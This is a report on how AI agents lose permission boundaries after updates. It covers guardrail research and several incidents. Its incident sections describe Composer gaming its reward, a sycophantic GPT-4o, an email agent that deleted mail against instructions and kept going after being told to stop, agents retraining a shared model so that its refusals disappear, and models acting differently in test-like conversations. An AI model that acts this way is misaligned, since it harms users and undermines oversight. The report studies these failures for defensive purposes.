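Noise would be a bigger problem with a language model, because its errors vary from run to run. If an unchanged agent makes random errors in 2% of cases, a second run will fail about 2% of the cases it passed the first time, which is four times the original tolerance. The retailer would have to run each test case several times and compare the error rates.

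### Updating rules that a program can check

In the credit simulation, a person supplied each new rule. In *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead proposes rules for a guardrail, which is software that allows or refuses an agent's actions before they take effect. Ordinary code checks the proposals and applies the accepted rules.

The system first turns each action into a typed event, a record with fields for the actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each field takes values from a fixed list. A rule allows or refuses events that meet a condition on these fields. If no rule covers an event, the rule set abstains and another mechanism can decide.

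Two rules r and r′ conflict if they give opposite decisions on at least one possible event:

d(r) ≠ d(r′) and scope(r) ∩ scope(r′) ≠ ∅

A rule's decision is d, and its scope is the set of events it covers. Regressions here also include events that the old rule set decided correctly but the new one abstains on.

The language model can make five kinds of edit. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

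| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Add | Allow refunds in store credit |
| Delete | Remove a rule for a payment tool that the retailer no longer uses |
| Rewrite | Extend a limit on card refunds to bank transfers |
| Split | Replace one $500 limit for everyone with separate household and business rules |
| Merge | Combine identical household rules for cards and bank transfers |

Suppose the existing rule blocks any unapproved refund above $500, and the model adds a rule that allows unapproved business refunds up to $2,000. Both rules cover an unapproved $900 business refund, so the verifier rejects the new set and returns such a refund as a counterexample. The model can then split the old rule.

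The verifier rejects invalid or conflicting rules but allows regressions. The system searches for rule sets that repair many failures and preserve many successes, then picks the set with the highest minimum of its repair and preservation scores. A set that scores 0.9 on repairs and 0.8 on preservation therefore beats one that scores 0.7 and 1.0, even though the second preserves every success.

A rule that passes verification takes effect only once there is enough evidence for it. At the default settings, it needs 13 supporting examples if none contradicts it, about 32 if one does and about 51 if two do. Later contradictions can suspend the rule. The threshold is lenient, because it requires only that the median estimate of the rule's error rate be at most 5%. By the system's own calculation, a rule that barely passes has almost an even chance of exceeding that rate. Requiring 95% confidence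 that the error rate is at most 5% would take 58 supporting examples with no contradictions. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the examples that inspired a rule can also count as evidence for it, which makes the estimate optimistic.

The researchers tested VEPA on three collections of recorded agent behaviour. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that here gives equal weight to allowing safe actions and refusing unsafe ones. On a mix of all three collections, VEPA scored 0.86 on the events its rules covered, compared with 0.80 for the best system that stores its safety lessons as text. On the individual collections, its lead over the strongest alternative ranged from 0.02 to 0.09, and its rules eventually covered 80% to 89% of events. After updates, 3.8% of VEPA's previously correct decisions became wrong, compared with 8.5% for the same text-based system. Removing the verifier lowered VEPA's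 score by 0.13, and removing the evidence threshold lowered it by 0.03.

These tests did not reproduce the bias in complaints. The system usually received feedback on a random half of events, so it was as likely to get feedback on a wrongful permission as on a wrongful refusal. In the retailer's case, an overly broad rule could remain in force because the payments it wrongly allows count against it only if somebody audits them.

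The parser that fills in the fields is the weakest part of the design because it is usually a language model. If it records a household as a business, the rules will consistently approve the wrong refund. Missing information can also cause errors, because a rule that applies when the customer type is "not household" covers customers of unknown type unless its author excludes them. If the fields don't distinguish businesses from households, the system can't learn separate limits from feedback until someone adds that distinction.

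### Learning what an incomplete rule means

Sometimes an agent fails because it follows a written rule that is wrong. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline whose travel insurance covers cancellations "given health or weather reasons". The airline also means to cover other unforeseen events, so an agent that follows the text refuses valid claims.

In their system, a developer tests the agent before release and explains what it should have done. A second language model then adds or revises a note about a specific action, such as cancelling an insured flight. The note lists what the agent must check and who is eligible. The researchers tested the system on variations of tasks in which the written rule and the intended one differed. The table gives results for Gemini 3 Pro on 21 such airline tasks.

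| Feedback | Average success in one attempt | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| A person's exact clarification of the rule | 90% | 87% |

A bare complaint, as in the second row, tells the agent that something went wrong but not which part of the rule to change. Explanations helped much more, although the agent still applied the rule inconsistently. Its success rate on the original airline tasks rose from 66% to 70%.

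One revision fixed an error but caused another. After the agent wrongly refused an insured cancellation, the system broadened its note on eligibility. The agent then handled related cases correctly but also let a customer cancel for a voluntary reason, which was not eligible. A later test exposed the mistake, and the next revision separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. A deployed agent might never get that second correction, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to report it.

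Choi and colleagues' three main examples all involve written rules that were too strict, so the repairs made the agent more permissive. Their results are less informative about whether the method would tighten a rule that allowed too much. The notes are also text that a language model interprets, and no program checks a revision against earlier cases before the agent uses it. The retailer could use this approach during testing to work out what its rule should be, then write that rule in code.

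### Freezing the model and enforcing permissions

Akhtyamov argues that a regulated company should keep an agent's weights fixed and let only the harness change. The company can record why it made each harness edit, test it and restore the earlier version, whereas nobody can divide a weight update into separately named changes. Freezing the weights would also prevent damage from retraining and weight edits, but changes to the harness could still cause losses, and a supplier might still change a model it hosts.

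Even a frozen model can fail to follow an instruction. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" for rules that an operator enforces only by asking a model to follow them, and recommends enforcing precise rules in software wherever possible. Further training can make a model more reliable, but training is still only one layer of protection.

The software can work like AWS's service, which checks each tool request before allowing it. Baracaldo also advises keeping the rules in a separate store, so the retailer could raise the business limit there without changing the model or the application.

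Software can enforce a dollar limit but not every rule. Baracaldo notes that people cannot define hate speech or excessive flattery precisely enough for a deterministic check. The retailer would have the same problem with a rule against making payments to customers whose stories seem implausible. For rules like these, it would still have to rely on a model's judgement and test that judgement after each update.

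Fixed weights also limit what the agent can learn. If the base model can't do a task, and neither new instructions nor recombining existing components helps, engineers have to build something new. Akhtyamov accepts this limit for regulated uses, but it may be too restrictive for an agent that needs to learn difficult skills from experience.

### Facts the software needs

Enforcement in software also fails when the software lacks a relevant fact. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) tested five models on requests that looked harmless but broke a company rule for reasons the agent could not see. In one case, a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder has an ordinary name but contains pay guidance meant only for managers and the personnel department.

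The models broke the rules in 90% to 98% of the 60 risky cases. When the researchers put general company rules in the instructions, the average violation rate fell from 95.3% to 40.7%, although the models still had no information about which files or people the rules covered. The benefit varied widely, and one model still broke the rules in 85% of cases. The system prompt also instructed the models to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably raised the violation rates.

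An external checker with access to the hidden facts did much better. It simulated the effect of each action on a map of the company's people, documents and projects, then checked the result against seven rules. It classified 93% of the models' runs correctly, blocking 267 of the 304 violations and wrongly stopping only five safe runs. But Wu and Gong built both the test cases and the checker, and they gave the checker a complete set of facts.

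Real records are less complete. In a separate test, the checker caught every violation when it had all the facts. When the researchers removed a random 20% of the people and documents from its records, it caught 80% on average, and with half removed it caught 52%. Removing the labels for how widely people and documents could share information reduced the figure to 40%. The checker raised no false alarms as its records shrank, so the missing facts only caused it to allow violations, which produce few complaints.

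The refund limit depends on such facts too. The software needs data showing whether the buyer is a business and, if the limit applies to the order's total refunds, how much the retailer has already refunded. It could block the refund when a fact is missing, but the resulting complaints would put pressure on staff to relax the check.

### Keeping the rules in order

Once a limit is moved into software, someone has to maintain that software. Rules can also conflict as they accumulate. Baracaldo gives the example of an agent that is forbidden to send emails but must alert an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm.

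Checks written by AI systems also need testing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, had language models write small programs to detect unsafe actions. On average, more than 20% of the new programs contained security weaknesses, and the share was 50% for one combination of model and subject. A separate auditing step reduced the share from 44.8% to 8.2% for one model's programming checks. These figures are approximate because a language model identified the weaknesses. The audit checked for insecure code, not for secure programs that apply the wrong refund limit.

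An admission gate is therefore useful for changes to enforced rules as well as changes to the agent. Before the retailer changes a limit, it can run the new code on household and business refunds just below, at and above each threshold. These tests take little effort and give exact results because the code returns the same answer every time.

### Changes under the EU AI Act

European law also treats planned changes differently from unplanned ones. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

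Akhtyamov suggests that a company could meet this condition by documenting the edits a system may make and the gate each edit must pass. This is easiest when the edits come from a fixed list. If a language model can write any instruction, the company can describe the testing procedure in advance but not the changes themselves. No regulator has reviewed the proposal.

The exception may not cover ordinary patches by staff. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". When an employee rewrites an agent's instructions, the change isn't automatic, so the company would have to ask whether it is a substantial modification. That can be hard to judge, and *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the definition as vague.

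These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A lender's screening agent could come under these rules, depending on its role in assessing people's credit. An ordinary refund agent probably would not, so the retailer would have to decide which patches need a new test.

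## Reports from deployed systems: updates that undid earlier behaviour

Companies often release several changes together and rarely explain publicly why a release went wrong. The table lists well-documented exceptions from 2025 and 2026, along with a failure that an agent's owner reported.

| System | What changed | Behaviour lost | How people found out | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Training added a reward based on users' ratings | Balanced answers | OpenAI monitored early use and feedback | The new reward favoured flattery |
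| ChatGPT, from GPT-5.1 | Training for a "Nerdy" personality rewarded creature metaphors | Plain wording in other modes | The habit grew until it was hard to miss | Interference |
| Grok, July 2025 | A code update brought back old instructions | Restraint in hateful discussions | xAI noticed the posts the next morning | Conflicting instructions |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning | Some ability on hard tasks | Users complained | A deliberate trade-off |
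| Claude Code, March 2026 | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning | Memory of why the agent had acted | Users complained | Context loss |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of messages | Some coding quality | Anthropic ran broader tests | Competing instructions |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | The agent moved from a test inbox to a much larger one | Waiting for permission to delete | The owner watched it happen | Context loss, by her account |
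| Composer, by March 2026 | Cursor retrained the model on live use | Valid tool calls and normal editing | Monitoring, at least for the editing | Loopholes in the reward |

Only the "Nerdy" case looks like interference, in which training for one setting changes behaviour in another. In the other two retraining cases, the reward directly favoured the new behaviour. Investigators traced the remaining failures to instructions, settings or missing text.

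### Flattery in ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It was noticeably more sycophantic, putting pleasing the user ahead of being accurate or useful. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI closely, told Fortune (2025) that people might make major life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

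OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

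An invented example shows how two changes that are acceptable separately can fail together. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If one change makes the ratings 30% of the total reward, the candid answer still leads by 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.09. If another change halves the candid answer's lead on the main signal, it still leads by 0.15 without the ratings. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.015, and reinforcement learning will keep making it more likely.

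OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its scores on mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published description of intended behaviour discourages it.

The trial with users was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to get good ratings would do well in it.

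Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well in a trial, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and the user trial over the testers.

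OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, then began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

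OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It also planned to let interested users opt in to an early trial, and promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. A sycophancy test does not detect other unwanted habits, so these changes would help with the next problem of this kind only if somebody recognises it.

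Rolling back the April update to GPT-4o may not have solved the original problem either. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what sycophancy tests would have shown and whether the problem has gone away. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and restoring the earlier version would also have restored whatever sycophancy it already had.

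It is unclear whether the model forgot anything in the strict sense. OpenAI says it usually takes a pretrained base model and trains it first on good examples, then with rewards. If the April version started from that base, its weights had never contained the previous version's balanced behaviour, so it could not have lost it. If training continued from the previous version, the new rewards may have overwritten that behaviour. Users experienced a regression either way, but it was caused by a reward that favoured flattery, whereas in the experiments harmless data weakened refusals as a side effect.

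This case also involves a chatbot. The reported failures were in what the model wrote, and none involved limits on what actions it could take. The case is relevant to agents because developers train and release them in similar ways. A refund agent, for example, could learn from satisfied customers to issue refunds without asking for approval. But OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, partly because it appeared in ordinary conversations with an enormous number of people. An agent that skipped an approval step in one request out of a hundred could go unnoticed for much longer.

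### A habit that spread

A less serious problem in later OpenAI models took much longer to notice. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that there was no sharp drop in a test score that could be traced to a particular change. A single goblin in an answer was harmless, but the habit became hard to miss over several generations of models.

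The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced them to a reward for the optional "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured creature metaphors. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so it produced about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

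The other third of the mentions came from other modes, because a feedback loop during training had spread the habit to them. OpenAI switched off the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward. A similar process could make an agent apply a business refund limit to households. The retailer would need to test household cases after training on business ones, even if the training was meant for only a small group of customers.

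### Old instructions in Grok

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler in replies to users. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI investigated and blamed a code update from about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The update had unexpectedly restored a set of deprecated instructions, and it stayed live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

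xAI then ran experiments to find which lines had caused the problem. Its explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces, identifies three. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others asked it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In a hateful discussion, following these lines meant continuing in the same spirit. xAI concluded that they led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances.

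According to xAI's explanation, Grok's instructions conflicted and it followed the wrong ones. Nothing in the explanation suggests that new training had erased the earlier restraint. xAI removed the deprecated code, redesigned the surrounding system and published the new system prompt.

The retailer could make the same kind of mistake if a software update loaded last year's instructions, which were written before the approval rule existed. Someone who checked only the current instruction file would find the $500 limit there and no recent edits. An engineer would need a record of the full text the model received to find the fault.

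Other evidence makes xAI's explanation less certain. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, encouraging the chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 12 July, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model (Maginative, 2025). The restored lines may have triggered the failure, and the weekend edit and the model's training may have made it more likely.

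### Three changes to a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code. In spring 2026, users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes around the model, none of which altered its weights. Anthropic's API, through which other companies use the same models, was unaffected, so a test of the model alone could have missed all three problems.

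On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting had performed slightly worse but responded much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic restored the higher level on 7 April. The loss of ability was a tradeoff Anthropic had accepted for speed, not a case of forgetting.

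The second change did cause context loss. Claude Code normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, where the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a feature to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, making the session cheaper to resume. A bug made the program clear reasoning again on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current step.

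Users saw the agent repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. A refund agent with a similar fault might still have its approval rule but no longer have the reason it put a particular refund on hold.

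On 16 April, Anthropic tried to make its new Opus 4.7 model less wordy by adding an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. After more complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The demand for brevity had interfered with coding, though the model was still able to write good code.

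Detecting small losses like this takes many test tasks. Suppose an agent solves 80% of test tasks before a change and 77% afterwards. A company that tested each version on different tasks would need about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks for both versions would usually reduce the number, but a few hundred could still be too few.

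The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback. Outside the company, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ (2026) reports that she found the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's explanation fits many of the symptoms she described but does not confirm all her claims. She could use her records to show that behaviour had changed, but needed Anthropic to connect the change to its releases.

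Anthropic now plans to test every change to the system prompt separately for each model, and to release risky changes gradually after a waiting period. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers receive.

### An email agent that lost its instruction

The case closest to the refund agent's approval rule involved no update. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, used an agent built with OpenClaw to help manage her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. According to Fortune (2026), this had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

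Her real inbox was much larger. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that its size triggered compaction of the conversation, during which the agent lost her original instruction. It then began deleting email in bulk. Her screenshots show that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m. and told it to stop three times over the next three minutes. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

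The experiments on summaries make Yue's explanation plausible, but the missing instruction alone cannot explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop. The complete log would show whether the harness held back her new messages until the agent finished its current work, or the model received them and carried on.

Accounts also differ on the damage. Fortune reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* more cautiously describes an attempt to delete her emails and attributes the cause to Yue. One command in the screenshots targeted every message older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep.

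Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The weeks of successful testing had been reassuring because the agent, the instruction and the type of task were the same, but the tests on the small inbox had apparently never shown whether the instruction would survive compaction. Read-only access to the real inbox would have prevented the deletions regardless of what the agent remembered.

### Retraining a model several times a day

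Cursor, which makes a programming editor, changes its model much more often than most companies do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer, the model behind its coding agent, on live use. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for significant regressions and releases it if the results are good. Each cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, an earlier model that suggests code as people type, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next step.

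This speed should help the model retain earlier behaviour, because it keeps the training data fully or nearly on-policy. In a comparison with live users, Cursor's method increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

But Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example brought no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

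Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that edits were declining and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. In both cases, training had taught the model a bad strategy, so methods that only protect old weights would not have fixed the cause.

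The fix for the second problem, Composer's excessive caution, could also weaken permission boundaries. A reward that discourages unnecessary questions could discourage necessary ones too, even though Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to exploit its reward undetected, because they are trying to get work done and will notice when the model fails. This works best when the mistake also harms the person giving feedback, so it works better with a programmer who gets broken code than with a customer who gets an unauthorised refund.

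### Testing a system that keeps changing

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that a safety test result applies only while users receive the version of the model that was tested. If the weights keep changing during use, the result describes a model that no longer exists. Frequent retraining strengthens this argument because it also changes the weights after testing.

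In the article's example, a coding assistant refuses to help exploit a security flaw. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may gradually start to comply whenever someone objects. It could also learn to behave more cautiously in conversations that resemble tests, which would make later test results misleading.

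The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that leading models did not yet learn continuously at scale. Composer does not quite fit its description of continuous learning either, because Cursor tests each version before release and keeps the weights fixed until the next one. An evaluation of one version is therefore valid until the next replaces it, perhaps only five hours later. That limits how much testing is possible, and human experts cannot spend days with each version.

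Small losses can also accumulate. A company that released a new version every five hours would release about 34 a week. If each version scored 0.1 percentage points lower than the last on the approval rule, the score would fall by about 3.4 points in a week. The company would be unlikely to detect this decline by comparing consecutive versions, but would see it by comparing each new score with the best earlier one.

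An agent may retrain itself when its operator has not planned an update. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) found in controlled experiments that agents doing routine maintenance could retrain and replace the model they shared with other services, and that such changes could remove a learned refusal.

Repeated testing is one reply to the argument, but according to the Oxford article, a model that learns from every interaction might learn to pass the tests instead of behaving safely. A developer can reduce this risk by testing a frozen copy and keeping the test cases out of the training data. Repeated testing still takes effort, and Yue's experience shows that an unchanged agent also needs testing under new conditions.

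The article also suggests requiring a new evaluation when a model moves too far from the version evaluators tested. Falling scores on the approval rule would be a better trigger than distance between weights, which predicts damage poorly. Another proposal is to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact after each update. This could be faster than testing thousands of requests, but models have several overlapping ways to refuse, so for now such checks can only supplement tests of behaviour.

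Staged release limits how many people a bad update affects, but it also limits how many rare cases the company sees. If the retailer gave a new version 5% of its traffic, that version would handle about five large household refunds a week. Even if it skipped approval for 20% of them, the chance of seeing no breach would be 33% after one week and about 1% after four. Staff would also have to check those refunds directly.

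Rollback is the last protection, and it depends on the developer finding the problem while the old version is still useful. Anthropic took 15 days to fix the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning. A system updated every five hours would go through 72 versions in that time. Returning to the last good version would discard everything the model had learned since, including any repairs, unless the developer had kept a log of each update and its training data and could retrain without the faulty part.

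### What the incidents leave uncertain

None of these accounts includes a control group that used the old version under the same conditions throughout the failure. The best causal evidence comes from Anthropic's test of its length limits, because engineers removed individual lines and reran the same tests. xAI also tested individual instructions, but its explanation gives no measurements. In most of the other cases, the company or owner inferred the cause afterwards from several changes made close together.

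OpenAI has not published how it weighted its reward signals or the model's sycophancy scores from before and after the April update, so outsiders cannot measure how much of its earlier behaviour the model lost or how much users' ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have" played a part. Companies also have an interest in describing a failure as a specific fault they have already fixed.

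The cases that become public are probably unrepresentative. Hateful posts and a deleted inbox attract attention, and a popular coding tool has thousands of users who can compare experiences. An internal agent that begins to skip one approval step may have a few dozen users, none of whom object. The public incidents are therefore not enough to estimate how often updates weaken permission boundaries. Companies would need to publish before-and-after results for routine updates, including those that caused no visible problem.
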